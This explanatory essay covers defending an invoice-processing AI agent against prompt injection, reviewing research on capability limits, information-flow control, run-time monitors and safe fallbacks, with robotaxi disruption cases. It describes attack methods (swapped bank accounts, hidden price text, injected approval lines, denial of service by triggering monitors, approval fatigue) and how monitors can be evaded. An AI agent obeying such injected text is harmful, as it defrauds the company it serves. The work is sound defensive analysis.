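OpenAI's *Designing AI agents to resist prompt injection* (2026) recommends the same approach, using the example of customer service. Customers will sometimes deceive an employee who can give refunds, so companies use software that caps refunds. OpenAI advises developers to ask what controls a human would have in the agent's position.

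OpenAI also explains why filtering the input isn't enough. The best injections now resemble ordinary business messages, and detecting one is as hard as detecting a lie, often without the necessary context. One such email, reported in 2025, succeeded 50% of the time in testing. ChatGPT therefore uses Safe Url, which is meant to detect when the model is about to send information from a conversation to a third party. If it does, it either asks the user to confirm or blocks the transmission. The post gives no failure rate for Safe Url, so it is better evidence for the design principle than for this defence.

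In December 2025, David C of the UK's NCSC argued more pessimistically in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)* that prompt injection may never be fully mitigated. SQL injection, in which data typed into a form becomes a database command, can be reliably prevented by keeping data separate from commands, but a language model has no separate channel for data. David C calls the model an "inherently confusable deputy", meaning that someone with few privileges may always be able to trick it into using its own. The advice to developers is therefore to plan for an attacker with direct access to every tool the model can call, and to avoid language models where they can't tolerate the remaining risk.

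Models have become much harder to fool since then, and OpenAI expects that a maximally intelligent model would resist social engineering better than a person. This is a good reason to expect fewer successful attacks. But even a very low success rate doesn't guarantee that the model will resist every text, so the argument for limiting the agent's actions remains sound.

**Who can write to what the agent reads.** David C relays a rule from a discussion between the developers Simon Willison and Baibhav Bista: when a model processes a party's information, its privileges drop to those of that party. A supplier can ask the company for money but can't pay itself, so an agent that has read a supplier's invoice should only be able to request a payment.

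To apply this rule, the company has to know which steps an outsider's text can influence. NVIDIA's *Agentic Autonomy Levels and Security* explains that developers can trace this influence when a workflow's steps run in a fixed order, but that tracing it becomes almost intractable when a model chooses each step and can loop back to earlier ones.

**Which principal authorised the action.** *CyberLLM* (Petrovic, Jeddou and colleagues, 2026) checks four things before an agent acts: whether its objective is allowed, whether the action fits the objective, whether every input came from an authenticated source, and whether the action writes only to trusted destinations. The stolen-mailbox attack would pass the first two checks and might pass the third, since the mailbox is genuine, but a new bank account should fail the fourth. The paper's benchmark measures how many vulnerabilities the system finds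 in car software, so it doesn't show how well these checks stop attackers.

A person's approval has to be specific. *On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection* (Dongol, 2026) describes an assistant that reads an email, gets its user's approval for a reply and sends it. If the approval covers whatever message comes next, an instruction in the email can make the assistant send private data first. That also uses up the approval, so the real reply never goes out. If the approval covers only the exact reply, the injected message gets through only if it is identical to that reply. An attacker who can time the messages might still learn whether the private data equals the reply, a much smaller leak. The clerk should therefore approve a particular account, amount and order, and the payment program should reject anything else.

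### Keeping instructions and data apart, and the cost in completed tasks

Operating systems can mark a region of memory as data so that the computer never runs it as code. Language models have no widely adopted equivalent, as *Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems* (2026) points out, so developers have to build the separation around the model.

Girrens and Wang (2026), in *SPA*, tested one such design. Their opening example is an invoice that contains both a malicious instruction and an attacker's account number. The agent stores it on Monday, and on Tuesday the user asks the agent to pay it. The instruction could change the agent's plan, but the account number could redirect the money even if the plan is correct. The design deals with both in three steps:

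1. A planning model reads the user's request and writes a complete plan before any tool runs. It never sees what the tools return.
2. A checker labels every value in the plan by how trustworthy and how confidential it is, and rejects the plan if a value would reach a tool that shouldn't receive it.
3. An ordinary program carries out the plan exactly as written. Where the plan requires someone to read untrusted text, a second model without any tools does so.

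With only two levels of trust, 1 for trusted and 0 for untrusted, a value $y$ that depends on $x_1, \dots, x_n$ has the trust level

$$I(y) = \min\bigl(I(x_1), \dots, I(x_n)\bigr).$$

A summary of a stranger's email is therefore as untrusted as the email. A tool that requires level 1 can't run if any of its inputs is at level 0, or if an untrusted value determines whether it runs. The second condition would prevent the invoice agent from ever paying, because the agent pays only if the invoice matches the order, and the invoice is untrusted.

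Girrens and Wang ran 949 attacks using AgentDojo, a benchmark with 97 tasks in simulated office, chat, travel and banking software. They used a small model, GPT-5.4-nano.

| Version | Tasks completed without an attack | Successful attack runs |
|---|---|---|
| Plan first, no label checks | 51 of 97 | 4 of 949 |
| Plan first, with label checks | 27 of 97 | 0 of 949 |

The share of completed tasks, weighted by the number of attacks in each kind of software, fell from 53.0% to 29.0%. The label checks kept 24 tasks from being completed and prevented four successful attacks. All four attacks were in banking, where they made up 2.8% of 144 attack runs, so the benefit was concentrated in the kind of work the invoice agent does.

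Girrens and Wang didn't test an undefended agent, so it is unclear how much of the low attack success rate came from planning first and how much from the model ignoring injections. They also used a fixed set of attacks. A larger model might complete more tasks, but about 53% of the runs with label checks ended because the checker rejected the plan, and a better model can't always avoid those rejections.

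An earlier design, described in *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025), had better results. It hides untrusted text in variables, which the planning model can pass on without reading. If the plan depends on something in the text, a model without tools extracts an answer in a fixed format. With suitable policies enforced, the design stopped every attack in AgentDojo. It also completed 8% more tasks than a basic agent when both used GPT-4o, and 16% more when both used OpenAI's o1, though these models are now old. The fixed format keeps instructions out of a yes-or-no answer, but if the format calls for an account number, an attacker can still supply their own.

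The simplest rule is to take away the dangerous tools before the agent reads anything untrusted. Dongol gives a computer-checked proof that if the agent never gets these tools back, an injection can't make it leak anything it wouldn't leak otherwise. The proof assumes that each injection triggers only one tool call and that whether the model obeys doesn't depend on secrets. It covers only leaks, so it doesn't apply to a payment that goes to the wrong account. An agent under this rule can no longer answer an email after reading it. Dongol also notes that a monitor that refuses every action is trivially secure, so developers have to check separately that the agent still does its job.

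### The invoice agent's domain, rewritten

The company can use these ideas without adopting any one design in full. It splits the agent into a model that reads invoices but has no tools, and an ordinary program that prepares payments. The new domain starts from the attacker description above and adds these conditions.

| Condition | Permitted values | What enforces it |
|---|---|---|
| Text in the invoice | Anything, including text by an attacker | Nothing |
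| Output of the reading model | Invoice number, order number, quantities, prices and total | The program discards everything else |
| Memory of the reading model | None between invoices | The program starts the model afresh each time |
| Recipient's account | The one on record for the supplier named in the order | The program copies it from the record |
| Change of bank details | Only by accounts staff, after they phone the supplier on a number already on record | Access rights and a staff procedure |
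| Match | Goods delivered, order unpaid, and quantities and prices equal to those in the order | The program makes the comparison |
| Amount | Under 5,000 euros for all invoices on one order together | The program adds them up |
| Approval | A clerk approves the exact account, amount and order | The program rejects any other payment |

The old rows for format, language and data class stay in a second list of conditions for good performance on honest invoices. An invoice in Polish still goes to the clerk, but nobody relies on the language row to stop an attacker.

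The stolen-mailbox attack now fails. The attacker can send the same invoice for desk lamps with a new account number and completely fool the reading model, but the model's output has no field for a bank account. The program pays the real supplier, who was owed the money. When the real invoice arrives, the program finds that the order has been paid and sends the invoice to the clerk.

Other attacks fail for similar reasons. Writing "Approved for payment, no further checks needed" on an invoice has no effect because the model no longer decides whether the invoice matches. An instruction to reveal another supplier's prices fails because the reading model never receives those prices and can't send messages.

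Several attacks remain:

- A dishonest supplier can print a discounted price for the clerk to see and hide text that makes the model report the full price in the order. The company then overpays by the amount of the discount.
- An attacker who also controls the supplier's telephone can confirm a false change of bank details. The accounts staff faced this problem before the company had an agent.
- Anyone with access to a supplier's mailbox can send hundreds of odd invoices and fill the clerk's queue. A tired clerk may start to approve payments without reading them.
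- Someone who breaks into the supplier records can redirect every payment. The domain excludes this attacker, so the company needs other protection.

The maximum damage from a malicious PDF is now much smaller. Previously, an outsider with a stolen mailbox could have taken nearly 100,000 euros in a month. Under the new conditions, the text of an invoice can't cause a payment to an account that isn't on record. This holds only if the program and the access rights work correctly, but engineers know how to test ordinary software for such errors.

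The agent also does less work, because it can't pay an electricity bill that has no purchase order, update a supplier's bank details from an email, or accept a reasonable explanation for a difference in price. Suppose 600 of the 10,000 monthly invoices include a delivery charge or a note that the old agent could have handled. At four minutes each, they take a clerk 40 hours a month. At 40 euros an hour, that costs 19,200 euros a year, so the new domain pays for itself if it prevents one month with a 100,000-euro loss about every five years.

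The strict match accounts for most of that extra time, while the account row, which stops the stolen-mailbox attack, adds very little. The company could therefore relax the match and let the program accept up to 50 euros for delivery on each order. A dishonest supplier with 20 orders a month could then take at most an extra 1,000 euros a month, and the company can decide in advance whether the time saved is worth that risk.

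### Whether such an agent is still useful

One fair objection is that the rewritten invoice agent is hardly an agent any more, because its model fills in a form and a conventional program does the rest. People want agents because agents can read something unexpected and work out what to do next. In Girrens and Wang's test, the label checks stopped the agent from completing almost half of the tasks it could otherwise complete. Christodorescu and colleagues point out that users often give vague requests and expect the agent to fill in the details from what it finds along the way. The right permissions also depend on the task. An agent that comments on one issue in a software project needs different access from one that summarises it, and the user may ask for both in the same conversation.

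Strict separation limits an invoice agent fairly little but a general assistant a great deal, because the assistant's tasks depend more on the data it reads. Costa and colleagues call a task data independent if one sequence of tool calls and one final response solve it whatever the data contain. Paying matched invoices is close to this once the payment program does the comparison, because the model then does the same thing with every invoice. "Complete the tasks due today in my to-do app" is data dependent, because the agent can't know which tools it needs until it has read the list.

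Developers can recover some of the lost work. Girrens and Wang suggest labelling individual fields instead of whole documents, and raising a value's trust level after an explicit check. The comparison with the purchase order is such a check. *APPA* (2026) describes another system, Prudentia, that shows the agent the labels and policies and lets it choose between endorsing untrusted data and asking a person for approval. Asking a person is safer only if the requests are rare enough that the person keeps reading them.

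For some jobs the objection is correct. A coding agent has to follow manuals written by strangers, and a research assistant has to decide what to read next based on what it has just read. Their owners can still limit what these agents do without a person's involvement. NVIDIA argues that when a system has no tools for sensitive or physical actions, the main risk from manipulating it is misinformation. A research assistant that can read any website but can't send email or spend money is still useful, although users have to check its conclusions and send any emails themselves.

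## Detecting departure from the domain and stopping safely under attack

Limiting what an agent can do reduces the damage from a successful attack, but the company also needs to notice when an attack is under way. A run-time monitor is a program that watches a running system and can stop it. The monitor can miss an attack. It can also stop a system that was working properly, which is sometimes what the attacker wants.

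### What a monitor can check

*Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning* (Dario, Chenevier and colleagues, 2026) divides monitors into three types. An operational design domain (ODD) monitor compares current conditions with the declared ones. An out-of-distribution monitor checks for inputs unlike the model's training data. An out-of-model-scope monitor checks the model's output or intermediate values for signs that the model has made an error.

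The researchers built one simple monitor of each type for a model that finds the runway in images taken from a landing aircraft. The ODD monitor checked the aircraft's position and angle, including whether it rolled more than 10 degrees to either side. The out-of-distribution monitor measured four properties of each image, including brightness, and rejected images whose values were extreme compared with those of the training images. The out-of-model-scope monitor compared the model's internal values with those from earlier correct detections. The next table gives the results as shares of all 2,212 test images.

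| Monitor | Errors caught | Errors missed | Correct results rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 20.2% | 0% |
| Declared conditions (ODD) | 4.6% | 15.6% | 15.9% |
| Unfamiliar inputs | 4.1% | 16.1% | 15.0% |
| Signs of model error | 4.0% | 16.2% | 6.6% |
| All three | 9.7% | 10.5% | 31.1% |

Together the monitors caught nearly half of the errors, and they mostly caught different ones. But about three out of four rejections were false alarms, and Dario and colleagues concede that a safety-critical system couldn't run with so many interruptions. Better monitors would probably improve these rates, so the experiment is stronger evidence for combining types of monitor than for any particular error rate.

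Errors are hard to detect because a monitor doesn't know the right answer. Cheng, Luttenberger and Yan (2023), in *Runtime Monitoring DNN-based Perception (via the Lens of Formal Methods)*, list four indirect methods, and each has a counterpart for invoices:

- Redundancy compares the result with another source, such as a second sensor. The company could have a second model read the invoice and compare the totals.
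- Domain knowledge rules out impossible results, such as an object that breaks the laws of motion. On an invoice, quantity times price should equal the line total.
- Consistency over time catches sudden changes, such as a pedestrian who vanishes between two video frames. A supplier's bank account should normally be the same as last month.
- Some monitors examine the network's internal activity for unusual patterns. The company could do this only if it had access to the model's internal values.

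A model's confidence in its answer is a poor substitute for these checks. Cheng and colleagues trained a network to recognise handwritten digits and then showed it 10,000 pictures of clothing. The network classified about 4,000 of them as digits with at least 95% confidence.

A monitor also has to react in time. A car at 50 km/h travels about 14 metres for each second its monitor takes to recognise that the car has failed to detect a pedestrian. The invoice agent's monitor has to react before the bank sends the money, so an overnight check is useful for investigating a fraud but may be too late to prevent it.

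### Why a monitor can stay silent during an attack

The invoice from the stolen mailbox satisfied all seven rows of the agent's original domain, so an ODD monitor would not have flagged it. A monitor for unfamiliar inputs might not have flagged it either, because it differed from a normal invoice only in its account number.

Dario and colleagues likewise classify adversarial attacks as errors on familiar data, because the altered input still resembles the training images. In a second experiment, they added fog, blur and noise to the images and changed their brightness, but left the recorded position and angle of the aircraft unchanged. The ODD monitor checked only position and angle, so it could not detect any of these changes.

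With the mildest random noise, the monitor for unfamiliar inputs caught every error, but only by rejecting almost every image. With a medium level of frosted blur, it caught about one error in six. An attacker who knew which four properties it measured could try to keep them unchanged.

The remaining type of monitor looks for signs of error, and the researchers consider it the right type for adversarial attacks. But none of their test images came from an attacker, so the experiment doesn't show how well such a monitor would work against one. An attacker who can study or test a monitor may also find an input that fools both the monitor and the model.

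The most useful monitor for the invoice agent is therefore probably one that checks what the agent is about to do, such as whether a payment is going to the account on record. This check doesn't depend on detecting anything suspicious in the PDF.

### Being forced out of the domain

Engineers traditionally argue that a system is safe in a given environment and rely on a human operator to keep it there, as when a pilot avoids a storm. Koopman and Widen (2024), in *Redefining Safety for Autonomous Vehicles*, point out that an autonomous system has no such operator, so it has to keep itself within its domain. It should refuse to start a trip outside the domain. It also needs an acceptably safe response when conditions suddenly force it out of the domain, such as heavy rain on a day forecast to be sunny.

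This requirement applies whatever the cause, including when an attacker deliberately forces the system out of its domain and can choose the street, the hour and the number of cars.

Koopman and Widen also show that stopping can do harm. Emergency services in San Francisco reported at least 55 cases of robotaxis interfering with their work, and the fire department's count later reached 74. Often the cars hadn't hit anything but had immobilised themselves to avoid a crash, and were blocking emergency vehicles. Nobody established that this harmed anyone, but delaying a fire engine is a risk.

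Moving to a safer place can be worse than staying put. In one accident, another vehicle threw a pedestrian into the path of a robotaxi, which braked hard but still hit the person. The robotaxi stopped, lost track of the pedestrian, and then pulled over with the pedestrian underneath.

Koopman and Widen would count harm to the rest of society as a loss and would set rules that apply even when the car detects no danger of a crash. For example, a car might have to leave the traffic lane when a fire engine with its siren on is nearby, or avoid a street where another robotaxi is already stuck. They also want the car to be acceptably safe in whatever environment it actually encounters. No car could meet that standard against every attacker, since anyone can immobilise a car by slashing its tyres. The standard is more reasonable if it means that developers must plan how the car responds to being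 forced out of its domain as carefully as they plan normal driving.

### Robotaxis that people stopped on purpose

In July 2023, the activist group Safe Street Rebel protested against the expansion of robotaxis in San Francisco by putting traffic cones on the cars' bonnets. Mission Local (2023) followed the group for an evening and saw a Waymo and a Cruise car stop in the middle of Steiner Street. The cones did not change the street, the hour or the weather, so a check of those conditions would not have detected a departure from the domain. The activists said that company staff could arrive within about ten minutes, and that the group stopped about ten vehicles on its best night.

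The disabled cars blocked traffic, and the city's transport agency worried that they could also delay emergency services. The group tried to avoid cars with passengers but failed at least once because the windows were too dark. It is less clear why the cones worked. Mission Local wrote that the cars treat cones as signs of an emergency, but Waymo said the protesters misunderstood how its cars work. Neither robotaxi company answered when KQED asked for the reason.

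In July 2025, 50 people gathered at a dead-end street in San Francisco and each ordered a Waymo at the same time. Every car had a genuine customer request for a street that Waymo served. The cars drove there, but nobody got in. Fortune (2026) reports that the pile-up led Waymo to disable rides until the next morning, and Bedigan (2025) adds that it did so in the immediate area.

According to SFist (2025), Waymo charged each person 5 dollars for not taking the ride, so the stunt cost about 250 dollars in total. A monitor inside any one car would have registered an ordinary trip. Only a fleet-wide monitor could have detected the unusual number of cars going to one street.

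A fleet can also stop without an attacker. Torres (2025) reports that when a power cut knocked out traffic lights in San Francisco in December 2025, Waymos stopped in the middle of streets with their hazard lights flashing. If many cars share the same fallback, a single cause can trigger it across a city.

The most recent case is in Denver, where a man has been stopping Waymos since the service started there in September 2026. *Vigilante Driving Around Trapping Waymos With Orange Traffic Cones* (Tangermann, 2026) describes how he pulls up in front of a car, surrounds it with cones and throws eggs at it. Again, the cars were on streets they normally serve, and they did not move. Slashdot's *A Man In Denver Has Been Trapping Waymos* (2026) quotes a press report of at least 30 such episodes. Waymo had to take the cars out of service temporarily and spent about $2,000 on cleaning. Prosecutors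 have not filed charges because they found no damage and therefore no crime.

His motive is unknown. His Toyota is registered to a company that provides cars for Lyft drivers, so he may be competing with Waymo for passengers, but that is a guess.

These cases did little lasting damage, mainly because the people involved wanted to protest, amuse themselves or make a mess. Stopping is more dangerous when the car has a passenger. Barmann (2026), in *Waymo Under Fire For July 4th Traffic Debacle*, reports that vandals attacked a Waymo in San Francisco and left its passenger helpless and in grave danger. A stationary car is a sensible minimal risk condition in fog, but a bad one when attackers are standing next to it.

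### Text that makes an agent stop

A sentence can stop an AI agent, as a traffic cone on the bonnet can stop a driverless car. Developers train models to refuse suspicious requests, and they add monitors that stop the agent when a document seems to contain an injected instruction. An attacker who can't trick an invoice-processing agent into paying can still write a clumsy injection that it is sure to notice. If the agent then refuses the invoice or shuts down, the attacker has denied the company its service, and this attack works more reliably the more vigilant the agent is.

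Ordinary text can also trigger a stop. "Please disregard our previous invoice" is a normal sentence in a supplier's email, but it looks like an attempt to override earlier instructions. A supplier who overcharges might trigger a stop on purpose, hoping that a hurried clerk will check the prices less strictly than the program does. A hostile sender might trigger one just to make the company pay everyone late.

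Separating the reading model from the payment program reduces this problem but doesn't remove it. An invoice can't switch off the payment program, but the reading model may still reject a page that looks like an attack. The company then has to decide how much work to stop because of one page.

### What a monitor costs the invoice agent

Suppose 5 of the month's 10,000 invoices are hostile, and the company's monitor catches 80% of them and wrongly stops 1% of the honest ones.

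| | Stopped | Let through |
|---|---|---|
| Hostile (5) | 4 | 1 |
| Honest (9,995) | About 100 | About 9,895 |

If a share $\pi$ of the invoices is hostile, the monitor catches a share $d$ of those, and it wrongly stops a share $f$ of the rest, the probability that a stopped invoice is hostile is

$$P(\text{hostile} \mid \text{stopped}) = \frac{\pi d}{\pi d + (1-\pi) f}.$$

With $\pi = 0.0005$, $d = 0.8$ and $f = 0.01$, this comes to 3.8%. The clerk's queue will contain about 25 honest invoices for each hostile one, even though the monitor correctly passes 99% of honest invoices.

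The false stops still cost little compared with the nearly 5,000 euros the original agent could send to a thief. Reviewing 100 false stops a month, at four minutes each and 40 euros an hour, costs about 267 euros. The four true stops prevent losses of up to 20,000 euros if the clerk recognises all four attacks.

A clerk who has just cleared 25 honest invoices may not look hard at the next one. If the clerk releases one of the four hostile invoices the monitor stopped, two get through in total, including the one the monitor missed. A monitor that caught only 60% of hostile invoices but wrongly stopped 0.1% of honest ones would also let two through. The company might prefer it because the clerk would have only 13 invoices to examine, and about one in four would be hostile.

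Under the rewritten domain, an invoice that the monitor misses can no longer redirect a payment, but it might hide a discount from the agent. If the average hidden discount is 50 euros, four true stops save 200 euros a month, which is less than the false stops cost. Strictly limiting the agent's actions can therefore make a sensitive monitor unnecessary.

If the monitor has an 80% chance of catching each hostile invoice, independently of the others, it has a 33% chance of catching all five. An attacker who learns which invoices it stopped can further improve the chance of getting one through. The company should therefore send the same acknowledgement for every invoice, whether or not the monitor stopped it.

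### Choosing a fallback when the stop may be the aim

A company that halts the whole agent after any suspected attack gives every sender a way to shut it down. One suspicious PDF would then leave clerks to process about 480 invoices a day by hand. At four minutes each, that is 32 hours of work, or a full day for four people. If the agent instead set aside only the suspicious invoice, one clerk could handle it in four minutes.

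In *A Three-Layer Probabilistic Assume-Guarantee Architecture Is Structurally Required*, Bensalem, Dong and colleagues (2026) propose a check that can restrict an agent without stopping it. Before the agent acts, the check tests whether this is "a world in which we are certified to act". It also sets the agent's level of autonomy, its permitted tools and how long it may work before the next checkpoint. In their example, a care robot has to visit three rooms, but one is closed for a medical procedure. The check blocks that visit and lets the robot continue with the others.

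This position paper deals mainly with safety rather than attacks. Its check relies on an estimate of the current situation, which an attacker may be able to influence. Still, restricting only the affected part of a task is a good way to limit what an attacker gains from causing a false alarm.

Casper and Mindermann (2026), in *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities*, include a companion report on managing the risks of agents. It recommends a graduated response, from slowing or pausing an agent to isolating it and finally shutting it down, with controls that the agent can't tamper with. For the invoice agent, the steps could look like this:

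| Response | Evidence that justifies it | What an attacker gains by causing it |
|---|---|---|
| Hold one invoice | Suspicious text in that invoice | A delay to one payment |
| Hold one supplier's invoices | Several suspicious invoices from one mailbox | Late payment for that supplier |
| Stop all payments but keep reading invoices | A prepared payment to an account that isn't on record | Late payment for everyone |
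| Shut the agent down | Signs that someone has altered the program or the supplier records | Four clerks' work each day |

The more activity a stop halts, the harder it should be for an outsider to fake the evidence that triggers it. Any supplier can write suspicious text, so text alone should never stop payments to other suppliers. In the rewritten domain, a payment to an unrecorded account should be impossible, so if one appears, either the program has a bug or someone has broken into it. Stopping all payments is then the right response, even if an attacker wanted them stopped.

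An attacker can also overload the fallback. If someone sends 500 invoices that all trigger the monitor, the clerk's monthly queue grows from about 104 invoices to 604, and the work from 7 hours to 40. Casper and Mindermann's companion report warns about approval fatigue, in which people start to approve requests without reading them, and cites researchers who expect attackers to cause it deliberately. The company can group stopped invoices by supplier, so that one phone call deals with all 500.

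The company also has to decide what happens when the review queue is full. If invoices then go through automatically, an attacker can get a fraudulent one paid by sending enough decoys. Holding them is safer here, because the company can apologise for a late payment and pay any late fee, but may never recover money from a thief. An agent that reorders medicine for a hospital might instead need to let routine orders through. For a network-defence agent of the kind that Kang and colleagues describe, a complete halt could help an intruder.

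The fallback therefore belongs on the company's list of hazards, with an entry such as "stops paying suppliers because someone made it stop". Security engineers can rate how easy this attack is, just as they rate an attack that makes the agent pay.

### When to withdraw or reopen a domain claim

Even a good domain description can become outdated. The company can adapt four continual activities that ISO/SAE 21434 sets out for vehicle makers: monitoring sources of security information, evaluating events to see whether they reveal a weakness, analysing whether an attacker could exploit that weakness, and managing any vulnerability found. If a supplier reports a break-in, for example, the company first checks whether the agent trusts anything the intruder could change. If it does, the company works out the attack path and decides how to treat the risk.

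The companion report from Singapore adds that an agent's owner should set criteria in advance for releasing, updating and retracting it. Approval is an ongoing decision because an agent's memory, inputs and surroundings keep changing. The report also recommends that the program that looks for such changes run independently of the agent, since a compromised agent's reports about itself are unreliable.

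After some events, the company should withdraw a claim, which means it immediately stops relying on that claim. After others, it should reopen the claim, which means it re-examines the evidence while the agent keeps working.

| Event | Immediate response | What settles the matter |
|---|---|---|
| An attack succeeds | Withdraw the condition that failed | A repair that testers can't get around |
| A supplier reports a break-in | Withdraw that supplier's approval | A call to a number already on record |
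| The company wants a new model, tool or mailbox | Keep the old version until the tests are complete | Attacks on the new version as the company will use it |
| Someone publishes a new attack method | Reopen the feasibility rating | A test with that method |
| Monthly stops rise from 100 to 300 | Reopen the monitor's error rates | An explanation, such as a supplier's new invoice template |

An operator can withdraw a system from only part of its domain. In November 2026, California banned Waymo's cars from its freeways after several incidents, including one in which a car tried to drive past a rolling police roadblock. Hogan reports in *Waymo Is Recalling Its Robotaxis* that Waymo then suspended interstate driving nationwide and issued a recall, which it is carrying out through a software update. The cars kept running on local roads. The company running the agent could likewise stop it from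 paying one supplier, or from accepting delivery charges, without changing the rest of the domain.

The companion report describes an approach from Amazon Web Services in which systems automatically reduce their own autonomy when they detect a security event. This is quick, but it gives attackers another way to force a stop, so the company should limit the automatic reduction to whatever the event affects. A person should decide when to restore the old permissions.

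The report also suggests relaxing approval requirements for agents that have proved reliable. That is reasonable for errors that happen by chance, but a dishonest supplier can send correct invoices for a year and wait until the clerk no longer checks them. Before relaxing a requirement, the company should have testers attack the agent with that requirement removed, because a year without incidents may only mean that nobody has attacked yet.
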